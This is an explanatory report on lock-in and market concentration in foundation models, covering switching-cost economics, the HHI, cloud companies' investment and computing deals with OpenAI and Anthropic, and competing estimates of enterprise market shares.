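# Market concentration in foundation models and the precedent of database lock-in

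## What is lock-in, and what does the market for AI models consist of?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks. The best-known kind is the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the strongest models, and many other businesses pay to use them in their own products and back offices.

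Economists say a customer is locked in when the full cost of replacing a supplier exceeds the gain from a better or cheaper rival. A business that builds on one supplier's AI model may become locked in because its engineers have tuned their software to that model's behavior, its staff know the tools, and its contract may include rewards for staying. Companies that bought databases, the programs that store and retrieve business records, were in the same position for decades.

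It is unclear how far the comparison with databases holds. A request to a language model is mostly plain text, which a customer could in principle send to a competitor the next day. But many of the competing models run in the data centres of the same few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing at very large scale. A customer could therefore be free to change models but still be stuck with the cloud company that runs them.

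### From chips to applications

The supply of AI models has five stages. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the economic features of each stage. The table shows the main features.

| Stage | What it supplies | Features on the OECD's list |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that train and run models | High fixed costs, long development times, high switching costs |
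| Cloud | Rented computing in data centres | Heavy capital needs, economies of scale, switching costs and customer inertia |
| Data | Text, code and images for training | Exclusive partnerships, feedback from users' data |
| Foundation models | The trained models | High fixed and sunk costs, economies of scale in training and use, feedback from users' data |
| Applications | Chatbots, coding tools, business software | Network effects, switching costs, default positions, bundling |

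A table in a policy brief lists switching costs under chips, cloud and applications, but not under the models themselves. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the suspicion that the model may be the easiest part of the chain to replace.

One company can operate at several stages, which is called vertical integration. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, find in *Big techs' AI empire* (2025) that large technology companies operate at all five. They describe a loop in which a company with its own cloud can train better models, use of those models yields more data, and the data improves the next models. They do not settle how strong this loop is, because that depends partly on how much additional data still helps. Vertical integration also makes foreclosure possible, which means that a company denies or worsens its rivals' access to customers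 or to an input such as computing.

### Ways of buying a model

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the ways businesses get access to models. (Three of its four authors work for Microsoft or Amazon.) The direct way is through the developer's API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer charges by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word, and quotes prices per million tokens. Tokens that the customer sends cost less than tokens that the model writes, because the system processes a prompt in one pass but produces an answer step by step. Instructions that the customer sends repeatedly often cost the least, once the supplier has stored them. The customer buys no equipment and can change its usage from day to day, so metered access does little by itself to lock customers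 in.

A customer can also buy the model through a cloud company, often one that already holds its data and runs its other software. Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on its own platform. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have even more hosts, in some cases more than 20. Specialists such as Together AI and Groq compete to run these models faster or more cheaply.

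The market also includes aggregators. OpenRouter, the largest, gives customers a single interface to hundreds of models and lets them name a fallback in case their first choice fails. It charges a 5.5% fee on credit purchases. Customers who use their own account with a developer instead pay 5% of what each request would have cost with credits. Demirer and colleagues argue that aggregators increase competition by lowering switching costs. If so, the fee is roughly what customers pay to be able to switch models easily.

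Other businesses pay per user for an application with a model inside it. The application's maker chooses the model and may replace it, so a customer can be locked in to the application even if the model changes every few months.

What "changing supplier" means depends on how a customer gets access to a model. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon could move to Google's cloud and keep Claude, or stay with Amazon and replace Claude with another model available there. The two moves have different costs and take revenue from different companies.

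### What makes up a switching cost

A switching cost is everything a customer must spend or lose to replace one supplier with another. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a long survey of the economics, trace it to an investment specific to the current seller that the customer would have to repeat for a new one. For business software, four kinds of cost cover most cases:

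- Technical costs arise when engineers must rewrite and retest software that they built around one supplier's interface or tools.
- Contractual costs are exit fees, and discounts or credits that the customer forfeits by leaving.
- Learning costs are the time that staff need to become as good with the new product as they were with the old.
- Data costs come from moving records, or from converting them when the old supplier stored them in a format of its own.

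The kinds overlap. Cloud companies, for example, typically let customers bring data in free but charge "egress fees" to take it out, so the contract sets a price on moving data. *Dynamic Competition in the Cloud* (Biglaiser, Crémer and colleagues, 2026) separates such fees from the operational cost of moving, such as retraining staff and re-engineering software. The distinction matters in practice because a regulator can cap an exit fee, which the customer pays to the old supplier, but cannot simply abolish the weeks of engineering work that a migration takes, which are not a payment to anyone.

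Farrell and Klemperer also distinguish switching costs that a customer bears once from those that recur. A company that has learned to use both supplier A and supplier B can move between them freely, unless it must pay a fee each time it leaves. This is one reason economists care about multi-homing, the use of several competing suppliers or models at the same time. A customer that has already learned a second product can credibly threaten to leave, which helps it bargain even if it sends the second supplier little work. In Demirer and colleagues' data, most firms that used several models still gave one of them over 90% of their use. That could mean that multi-homing is weak, or it could mean that a little use of a second model is enough to make the threat credible.

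Switching costs are easily confused with network effects and economies of scale, which also help large suppliers. A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) distinguishes direct effects, as with telephones, from indirect ones, as when a widely owned type of computer attracts more software. A supplier has economies of scale if its average cost falls as its output grows. If training a model costs $100 million, that comes to ten cents per request over a billion requests, but only one cent over ten billion.

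The case of a supplier with only one customer shows how switching costs, network effects and economies of scale differ. The customer could still face a large switching cost, because that cost comes from its own past purchases. But it would get no benefit from network effects, and the supplier's economies of scale would be negligible.

Network effects and switching costs also affect market shares differently. Network effects can tip a whole market to one supplier, since buyers choose the product they expect to win. Switching costs alone tend to do the reverse, at least in simple models where a supplier charges all its customers one price. A supplier with many captive customers then earns more by keeping its price high than by cutting it to win new ones, so smaller rivals win the new customers and catch up. Economists call this the "fat cat" effect. Farrell and Klemperer note an exception: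 if the larger supplier also has lower costs, it may undercut the smaller ones and drive them out, and the market can tip. Foundation models have strong economies of scale, so this exception may be the more relevant case.

### Why a locked-in customer need not pay more in total

The standard model of pricing under lock-in has two periods, two identical suppliers and one customer. Suppose it costs a supplier 100 to serve the customer in each period, and switching suppliers between periods would cost the customer 30.

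In the second period, the rival can offer a price as low as 100. With the switching cost of 30, accepting that offer would cost the customer 130. The current supplier can therefore charge just under 130 and keep the customer, for a profit of just under 30.

Both suppliers anticipate this in the first period, when the customer is still free to choose. Whoever wins the customer then will earn 30 later, so each is willing to lose up to 30 to win. They bid the first price down from 100 to 70. The customer pays 70 and then 130, a total of 200, the same as it would have paid with no switching cost. With supply cost *c* and switching cost *s*, the two prices are *c* − *s* and *c* + *s*, which add up to 2*c* whatever the switching cost.

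In this simple case the customer does not need foresight, because competition between the suppliers protects naive and shrewd buyers alike. The price of 70 is below cost but not predatory, because the supplier is trying to win the customer's later business, not to destroy its rival. Farrell and Klemperer take this as a warning for competition policy, since neither customer lock-in nor any single price far above or below cost proves that competition has failed.

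By the same arithmetic, customers can be locked in even when prices are falling, as they are in AI. The OECD finds that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Suppose the cost of supply is 100 in the first period and 40 in the second. The customer then pays 70 in both periods, but in the second it pays 30 more than a newcomer would pay the rival. Had the first price been 100, the customer's bill would have fallen. A gap between what old and new customers pay for the same thing is therefore a better sign of lock-in than the change in a customer's bill over time.

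### When lock-in does raise the total

The comforting result depends on full competition at the start. Suppose that only one credible supplier exists in the first period, that a rival arrives in the second, and that the customer would pay up to 150 per period rather than go without. A customer that does not look ahead pays 150 and then 130, or 280 in total. One that does look ahead will pay no more than 120 at first, because it could wait a period and then buy from either supplier at 100. It pays 120 and then 130, or 250 in total. The excess over the 200 it would pay with full competition at the start is ordinary monopoly profit, and only the short-sighted customer pays extra for being locked in.

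Two suppliers at the start may not be enough either, if customers differ in their switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer report two models of this. In Yongmin Chen's model, two suppliers each charge old customers more than new ones, and customers with low switching costs leave. They can only go to the other supplier, which can therefore take them on at a profit. Each supplier knows that it will make money in the second period even if it wins nobody in the first, so it has less reason to bid low at the outset. Curtis Taylor extended the analysis to three or more suppliers. At least two of them then compete for every customer that leaves, and if their products are otherwise alike, they bid the profit away. The third and fourth credible suppliers of AI models therefore matter a good deal more than their sales might suggest.

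Arriving late can also shut out a rival with lower costs. If a newcomer can supply for 80 and the established supplier's cost is 100, the newcomer can win uncommitted customers at any price below 100. But if switching costs a committed customer 30 and only one period remains, the newcomer must charge that customer less than 70, at a loss, because the established supplier can cut its own price to 100. A newcomer that can survive on uncommitted customers alone enters easily, and the high prices that incumbents charge committed customers even protect it from competition. If it needs a large share of the market to cover its fixed costs and must offer everyone the same price, the established supplier's committed customers can keep it out. The problem is smaller in a fast-growing market, where many customers have yet to choose.

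Customers do not always get the full early discount. A supplier may spend its expected later profit on advertising and sales staff instead of lower prices, or may hesitate to offer a very low first price because it would attract buyers who leave when it ends. A supplier can also exploit locked-in customers by providing poor quality, which a contract that fixes only the price does not prevent.

On balance, Farrell and Klemperer think that switching costs usually raise prices and profits, but the question remains open. The economist Cabral first circulated a paper under the title "Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices", and maintained in a later version that the title remained valid. One reason prices can fall is that a supplier trying to lure customers away must charge less to compensate them for the cost of moving. Klemperer conceded that there was little convincing empirical evidence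 on profits. Switching costs are hard to measure because researchers mostly have to infer them from customers' reluctance to move, which is a poor guide to how locked in those customers are. Farrell and Klemperer cite one estimate for American breakfast cereals that put the average cost of changing brand at $3.43, more than the price of any box.

Biglaiser and colleagues, whose research was supported by a Microsoft grant, model two cloud computing companies over two periods. Customers' needs change between the periods, so some want to move. Each company sets one second-period price for everybody and charges an exit fee to those who leave. The familiar pattern of a low price followed by a higher one appears, but here customers lose overall because of the exit fee. A company that will collect a fee from a departing customer has less reason to hold its price down to keep that customer. When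 the two companies are the same size, each extra dollar of exit fee adds fifty cents to the second-period price.

The operational cost of moving, by contrast, does not affect that price in the equal-size case. It makes a company's own customers easier to exploit and the rival's customers harder to attract, and because both groups are charged the same price, the two effects cancel. In the two-period example above, the supplier could set a price for one captive customer, so the whole switching cost went into the later price. Large businesses often negotiate individually with software suppliers, which puts them closer to that example. Biglaiser and colleagues also find that if a regulator caps exit fees, cloud companies may have reason to make moving harder in other ways, such as by deepening customers' reliance on proprietary tools.

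### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the usual measure of how many serious rivals a market has. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares in per cent. If four suppliers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the HHI is 3,000. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so the one with 40 per cent contributes more than half of the total. A market with a great many tiny suppliers scores near zero, and a monopoly scores 10,000.

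If the two smallest suppliers merged, the HHI would rise by twice the product of their shares, 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the government's 2023 rules for reviewing mergers, classifies a market with an HHI above 1,800 as "highly concentrated". Officials presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, though the companies can rebut this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also reviews mergers, confirmed in February 2025 that the rules remained in force. Five suppliers of equal size produce an HHI of 2,000, so a market can be highly concentrated under these rules while customers still have a fair amount of choice.

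The HHI does not measure how easily customers can switch suppliers. It also depends on how the market is defined, and it treats every supplier as a separate company. If four model developers each had a quarter of sales and all rented their computing from the same cloud company, the HHI would be 2,500 for models and 10,000 for the computing they run on. If the cloud company then bought a third of the shares in each developer, neither number would change.

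## How did cloud and software companies gain their position in generative AI?

In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Earlier designs mostly processed a passage one word at a time, because each step depended on the one before. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, which lets engineers split the work among thousands of chips. Google was well placed to exploit this because it had owned the research company DeepMind since 2014 and had designed its own AI chip, the TPU, by 2016.

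But Google had published the method, and anyone could use it. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, built its GPT models on it (the T stands for transformer). Computing power was harder to get, and transformers kept improving as developers trained them with more of it. Citing a 2023 estimate, Gambacorta and Shreeti write that training a foundation model often costs more than $100 million. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Costs can also fall. Gambacorta and Shreeti point to DeepSeek, a Chinese model that reportedly cost far less to train than OpenAI's GPT-4. Still, a laboratory that wanted to lead needed more money and chips than donors were likely to provide.

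Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built exclusively for OpenAI and said it was one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers.

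These details come from the fullest public source on such deals, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). FTC staff used the agency's legal powers to obtain internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The companies supplied information until September 2024. The staff blacked out much of it, so it is often unclear which company a passage describes. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

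OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft extended its partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and put OpenAI's models into its search engine and office software. Demand for AI computing soon exceeded supply, and other developers reported waiting months for AI servers that year. One told reporters that it was "literally not possible" to get them without an existing contract or payment in advance. Cloud companies could therefore offer young developers earlier access to servers, which ordinary investors could not.

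Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Google invested $550 million in the company early in 2023 and agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon announced its own partnership with Anthropic in September 2023 and had committed $8 billion by November 2024. Like every company in the FTC's study, Google and Amazon had their own AI researchers, but internal documents suggest why the companies still wanted partnerships. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until it had a competitive model. Executives at one company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on developing models when they had already invested in a partner.

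Large technology companies provided 33% of the capital that AI firms raised in 2023, and nearly 67% of the capital that generative AI firms raised, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti. A few very large deals can dominate a single year's figures, so these percentages are weak evidence about later years.

### How invested money comes back

An investment tied to cloud spending works like this:

1. A cloud company pays a model developer $4 billion for shares.
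2. The developer promises to spend $4 billion on that company's cloud over five years.
3. As the developer trains and runs its models, it pays for computing, and the $4 billion returns to the investor as cloud revenue.
4. The investor keeps the shares.

The amounts match press reports of the first deal between Amazon and Anthropic. The investor can also pay in cloud credits instead of money, so the developer cannot spend the investment elsewhere.

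Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a model developer, which spends it all on the investor's computing services. If those services cost $2.4 billion to supply, the investor has bought $4 billion of shares for $2.4 billion. This is a saving only if the servers would otherwise have stood idle. If other customers would have paid full price for them, the investor has given up $1.6 billion of profit, and the shares have cost it the full $4 billion. The second case was probably closer to the truth during the computing shortage of 2023. The developer's commitment to buy computing is worth more to the investor in later years, when there may be spare capacity.

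The FTC staff call this pattern "circular spending" and note that it may reduce the investor's potential losses. One cloud company calculated that if its partner ran out of money, it would still recover the cost of the servers by renting them to others or using them itself. At least one company said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate, and that different teams had negotiated them. The companies' internal documents are better evidence, because employees wrote them for colleagues, and they suggest that several companies saw the two as linked. One company put the cloud commitment first on its list of reasons for the partnership.

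Such deals can also look attractive in the investor's accounts. Shares are an asset, so buying them does not count as an expense, while the money the AI company then spends with the investor counts as revenue. If a later investor pays more per share, the first one can record a gain without selling anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, $12.3 billion of it from revaluing its holdings after a new funding round.

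### What else the investors received

According to public reporting, all three partnerships gave the cloud company a share of the developer's revenue, including revenue from the developer's own API, in addition to equity and cloud revenue. The cloud company would therefore earn something even when a customer avoids its cloud and buys directly from the developer.

At least one agreement required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those on its own API. This effectively kept it from releasing a model on its own platform first or attracting customers there with a much better one. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards.

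Several agreements let the investor use the developer's technology, and some also let the investor test or sell it. At least one company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Engineers from one partner could work at the other, and one company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to continue the work alone.

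Developers also helped design the cloud companies' chips. One participant estimated that this had improved the chips' performance for their price. At least one cloud company wanted to make sure a major developer was not training its models only on a competitor's chips.

In return, the developers got money, discounts on computing, technical support, and a way to reach the cloud companies' existing business customers. Some of the discounts were much larger than those cloud companies advertise, but the FTC staff could not tell how they compared with the discounts other large customers negotiate privately.

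Model developers that relied on cloud companies for computing faced high switching costs. A change in OpenAI's public code suggests that the company was still moving to Azure 17 months after its 2019 agreement with Microsoft. Amazon and Google rent out their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips must replace them if it changes clouds. It may also have to rewrite software, because Amazon's programming tools for its chips don't work on other chips.

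### How OpenAI loosened Microsoft's hold

Until October 2025, the main limit on Microsoft's rights was an unusual clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that people saw this as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

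Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced on October 28, 2025, an independent panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI could now run products such as ChatGPT on any cloud, but until AGI its API had to stay on Azure, except for sales to US national security customers. Microsoft valued its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion.

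On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the announcements did not change their agreement. According to OpenAI (2026), Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which keep no record of earlier requests. Even stateless requests made through Amazon would run on Azure, and Microsoft would continue to share in OpenAI's revenue from partnerships with other clouds. The statement did not rule out Amazon hosting services that do keep such a record, as many agents must.

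That arrangement lasted two months. Under the amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft keeps its license until 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI's products will still reach Azure first unless Microsoft cannot or chooses not to support them. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total, and progress toward AGI no longer affects these payments. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling OpenAI's products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes this as what Microsoft received in exchange for giving up exclusivity.

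Amazon later completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI and held roughly 5% of the company by the end of July, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. The 27% figure for Microsoft's stake dates from October 2025. OpenAI has sold new shares since then, which will have reduced that percentage unless Microsoft bought more.

Microsoft had done well out of exclusivity. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-sharing payments. That is well above the $13.75 billion it had invested by late 2024, though the revenue figure does not subtract the high cost of supplying the computing. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI, which accounts for around 70% of its AI revenue, according to an estimate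 in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Microsoft therefore had good reason to be flexible, which may help to explain why it gave way.

### How Anthropic's commitments outgrew the investments

Anthropic took money from several cloud companies and never depended on just one. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two companies had paid roughly $51 billion for these stakes, which were worth about $308 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into shares, up to a limit it chose not to waive for the offering. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6%.

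None of these shares carries a vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an earlier version of the prospectus, a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of the board. Anthropic is therefore an independent supplier in the sense that no cloud company controls it. Amazon and Google have influence mainly through their contracts.

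Those contracts have grown much faster than the investments. The table compares the sums that FTC staff gathered from public reports with later ones. The latest figures for Amazon and Google come from Lichtenberg, and Microsoft's $44.9 billion comes from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Microsoft's November 2025 pledge to invest in Anthropic comes from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a weaker source.

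| Investor and developer | Invested, as of January 2025 | Cloud commitment at that time | Invested, latest figure | Cloud commitment, latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | More than $13 billion (October 2025) | A further $250 billion (October 2025) |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | About $18 billion | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
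| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | About $33 billion | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | – | – | Up to $5 billion pledged, plus shares bought in November 2026 | At least $44.9 billion |

In the early deals with Anthropic, Anthropic committed to spend about as much as the investor put in. Amazon's $4 billion figure excludes anything Anthropic promised in return for the second $4 billion. By late 2026 Anthropic had promised Amazon about six times what Amazon had invested, and Google nearly four times. OpenAI's additional commitment to Microsoft was about 18 times Microsoft's investment. Most of this spending therefore now has to come from customers, lenders and other shareholders.

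Anthropic's three commitments total $276.2 billion. It owes this money whether or not it uses the computing, so weak demand for its models would not reduce the amount, although it pays only as the cloud companies deliver the computing. By comparison, its public offering raised about $91.6 billion before expenses. A simultaneous private sale raised another $26.0 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

The buyers in that private sale were Google, Microsoft and five chip companies: Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of TSMC. Chip suppliers are thus starting to finance their customers, as cloud companies have done. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $42 billion of notes from Broadcom pay Anthropic's rent on chips, with interest added to the debt rather than paid in cash. At 9%, an unpaid debt doubles in about eight years. Rijo also reports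 that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so that money may be harder to get when Anthropic most needs it.

Anthropic also sells through cloud companies' marketplaces, which accounted for about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud company keeps a fee on each sale. The prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distributors and competitors all at once, and warns that the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to foresee or limit.

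### Who controls the computing?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 74% of the world cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for GPUs, the chips most developers use for AI, according to figures the OECD cites from Gambacorta and Shreeti. The market has grown quickly since then, so these figures only indicate the starting point. Even an equal split of the 74% among the three cloud companies would contribute about 1,825 points to the HHI, just above the US threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. Nvidia's share alone would contribute 8,100 points in the GPU market. The GPU figure overstates how much developers depend on Nvidia because it excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which are not GPUs. But a developer that moves from Nvidia to one of these chips becomes more dependent on a cloud company.

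New entrants would have to match very large investments. The five largest US technology companies made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026, though not all of this is for AI. The 2026 forecast is about seven times the $93.5 billion that investors paid in Anthropic's public offering.

Large companies have also bought smaller ones. Asoni and co-authors count 88 acquisitions by six large firms, 46% of the total, and 102 by all other buyers. Such counts treat small and huge purchases the same and tend to miss deals in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders without buying the start-up. The FTC staff describe three such deals from 2024, in which the chief executives of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI moved to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, respectively. In the Character.AI deal, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion and brought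 back Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper.

### Did the deals create competition or entrench the investors?

The best argument for these partnerships is that they created strong competitors to the investors' own models. OpenAI and Anthropic needed huge amounts of computing power before they had much revenue, and the cloud companies supplied it, often at a discount. Without these partnerships, Google might have faced much weaker competition from independent developers. The OECD finds that leadership in price and quality among language models now changes hands every few months, which would be surprising if the investors had managed to suppress competition in model development.

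Defenders of the deals can also argue that a cloud company may refuse to build a data centre for one customer without a long commitment, because it risks a large loss if the customer leaves. This argument is more convincing for the 2020 supercomputer, which Microsoft designed specifically to train OpenAI's models, than for ordinary AI servers. One cloud company noted in its own documents that it could rent those servers to someone else.

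Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC during the study, was more pessimistic. She said in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key inputs and reveal sensitive information. There is some evidence for the second concern. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed computing in short bursts and could not commit to long contracts. A shortage would have left some customers without chips anyway, but large reserved contracts determined which ones. The FTC staff did not know whether access had improved since then.

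FTC staff said that judging the effect on competition was beyond the study's scope, so *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, an opinion piece from the Lexington Institute, a think tank, reads too much into the study when it claims that nothing disturbing was found. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented in part. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) opened by stressing AI's promise for innovation and economic growth.

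The FTC staff found it unclear whether the developers could have obtained money and computing without accepting the other terms. Later events suggest that some of those terms reflected the developers' weak bargaining position more than any technical need. As OpenAI grew, it won the right to sell through every cloud, and Anthropic now buys computing from three cloud companies that compete for its business. A new developer without their revenue would probably have to accept worse terms.

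Amazon and Microsoft now each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each gains to some extent whichever developer does better. This need not weaken competition between the developers, particularly because the shares in Anthropic carry no votes. But a business that switches from one developer to the other may still raise the value of the same investors' shares.

The case for entrenchment is stronger for cloud computing than for models. Exclusive contracts have largely given way to very large purchase commitments. These let OpenAI and Anthropic use several clouds but commit much of their future spending to the established ones. A new cloud company that offered Anthropic cheaper computing in 2030 would compete with capacity that Anthropic must pay for anyway.

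## How concentrated is the market for AI models today?

Anthropic and OpenAI receive most of what businesses spend on AI models, but published estimates differ on which receives more. Two of the best-known estimates come from venture capital firms that have each invested in one of the two developers.

### What each measure counts

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's yearly report on AI in business, estimates that Anthropic received 55% of companies' spending on model APIs in 2026, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. The polling company Morning Consult ran the survey behind the report in September 2026. It questioned about 400 decision-makers at US companies, who oversaw more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news article about the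 report.

Ramp, which US businesses use to manage their spending, counts customers instead of dollars. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceX's AI division, which makes the Grok models. A business can pay several suppliers, so these percentages are not market shares. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

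A count of customers gives a small firm the same weight as the largest buyer, but Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the largest of 100 businesses with that spending pattern moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, each developer's customer count would change by one, but 80% of the group's spending would move to Anthropic. The gap between customer counts and revenue may widen. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) describes a shift from buying access for employees to paying for work that AI agents do, which lets a customer's bill grow without any new users.

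*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026) reports a survey of executives at 100 large companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in OpenAI, as the article discloses. OpenAI received about 56% of the surveyed companies' spending on models. Its models were in regular use at 78% of these companies, and Anthropic's at 44%.

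Other definitions produce other rankings. Of the 162 companies that named their main platform for building and coordinating agents in Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026), 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), Google leads OpenAI by 68% to 41% among companies running AI in production. But Google's figure covers "Google Cloud or Gemini", so it could include companies that run Claude in Google's data centres and is weak evidence of demand for Google's own models.

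| Source | Date | Sample | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | About 400 decision-makers at US companies | Share of API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Kharazian | October 2026 | US businesses on Ramp | Businesses that pay each supplier | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | 100 large companies in several countries | Share of spending on models | – | About 56% | – |
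| Marshall | August 2026 | 162 companies | Main platform for agents | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| VentureBeat | September 2026 | Organisations with at least 100 employees | Use in production | – | 41% | 68%, including Google Cloud |

Estimates differ most on OpenAI's share of spending, which is 31% in one Menlo Ventures estimate and 56% in a16z's survey. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because a16z published its survey between Menlo's two estimates, both of which put OpenAI's share below a third.

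The samples probably matter more. a16z surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and left out AI coding start-ups, which use a great many tokens. Anthropic does best in software development. Wang and colleagues warn that shares among start-ups may look very different. They also cite a separate panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. The definitions seem to differ too, since Menlo Ventures counts only API spending and a16z describes its figure more loosely as "wallet share".

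Each investor's survey ranks a company it has invested in first. Both firms had outsiders question the respondents, which helps, but an investor can still choose whom to survey and which market to report on. a16z also acknowledges that its sample was not random and may contain too many advanced users of AI. Ramp's figures come from payments, so they don't depend on what executives remember or choose to report. But Ramp's heaviest spenders are mostly start-ups with venture capital, and its records may miss models that customers buy as part of a larger cloud bill. Menlo Ventures' estimates are probably the best available for shares of spending in late 2026, despite the conflict of interest.

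None of these figures fully reflects application sales. In a16z's survey, Microsoft had the leading chat assistant and the leading coding tool at large companies. A company can therefore have a strong position with business customers without leading in models.

### The HHI for API spending

The squares of the market shares Menlo Ventures gives for 2025 are 1,600, 729 and 441, which add up to an HHI of 2,770. For 2026 they are 3,025, 961 and 81, which add up to 4,067. These totals are minimums because they leave out the smaller suppliers. But even if one company had the whole remainder, 12% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, the totals would rise only to 2,914 and 4,092.

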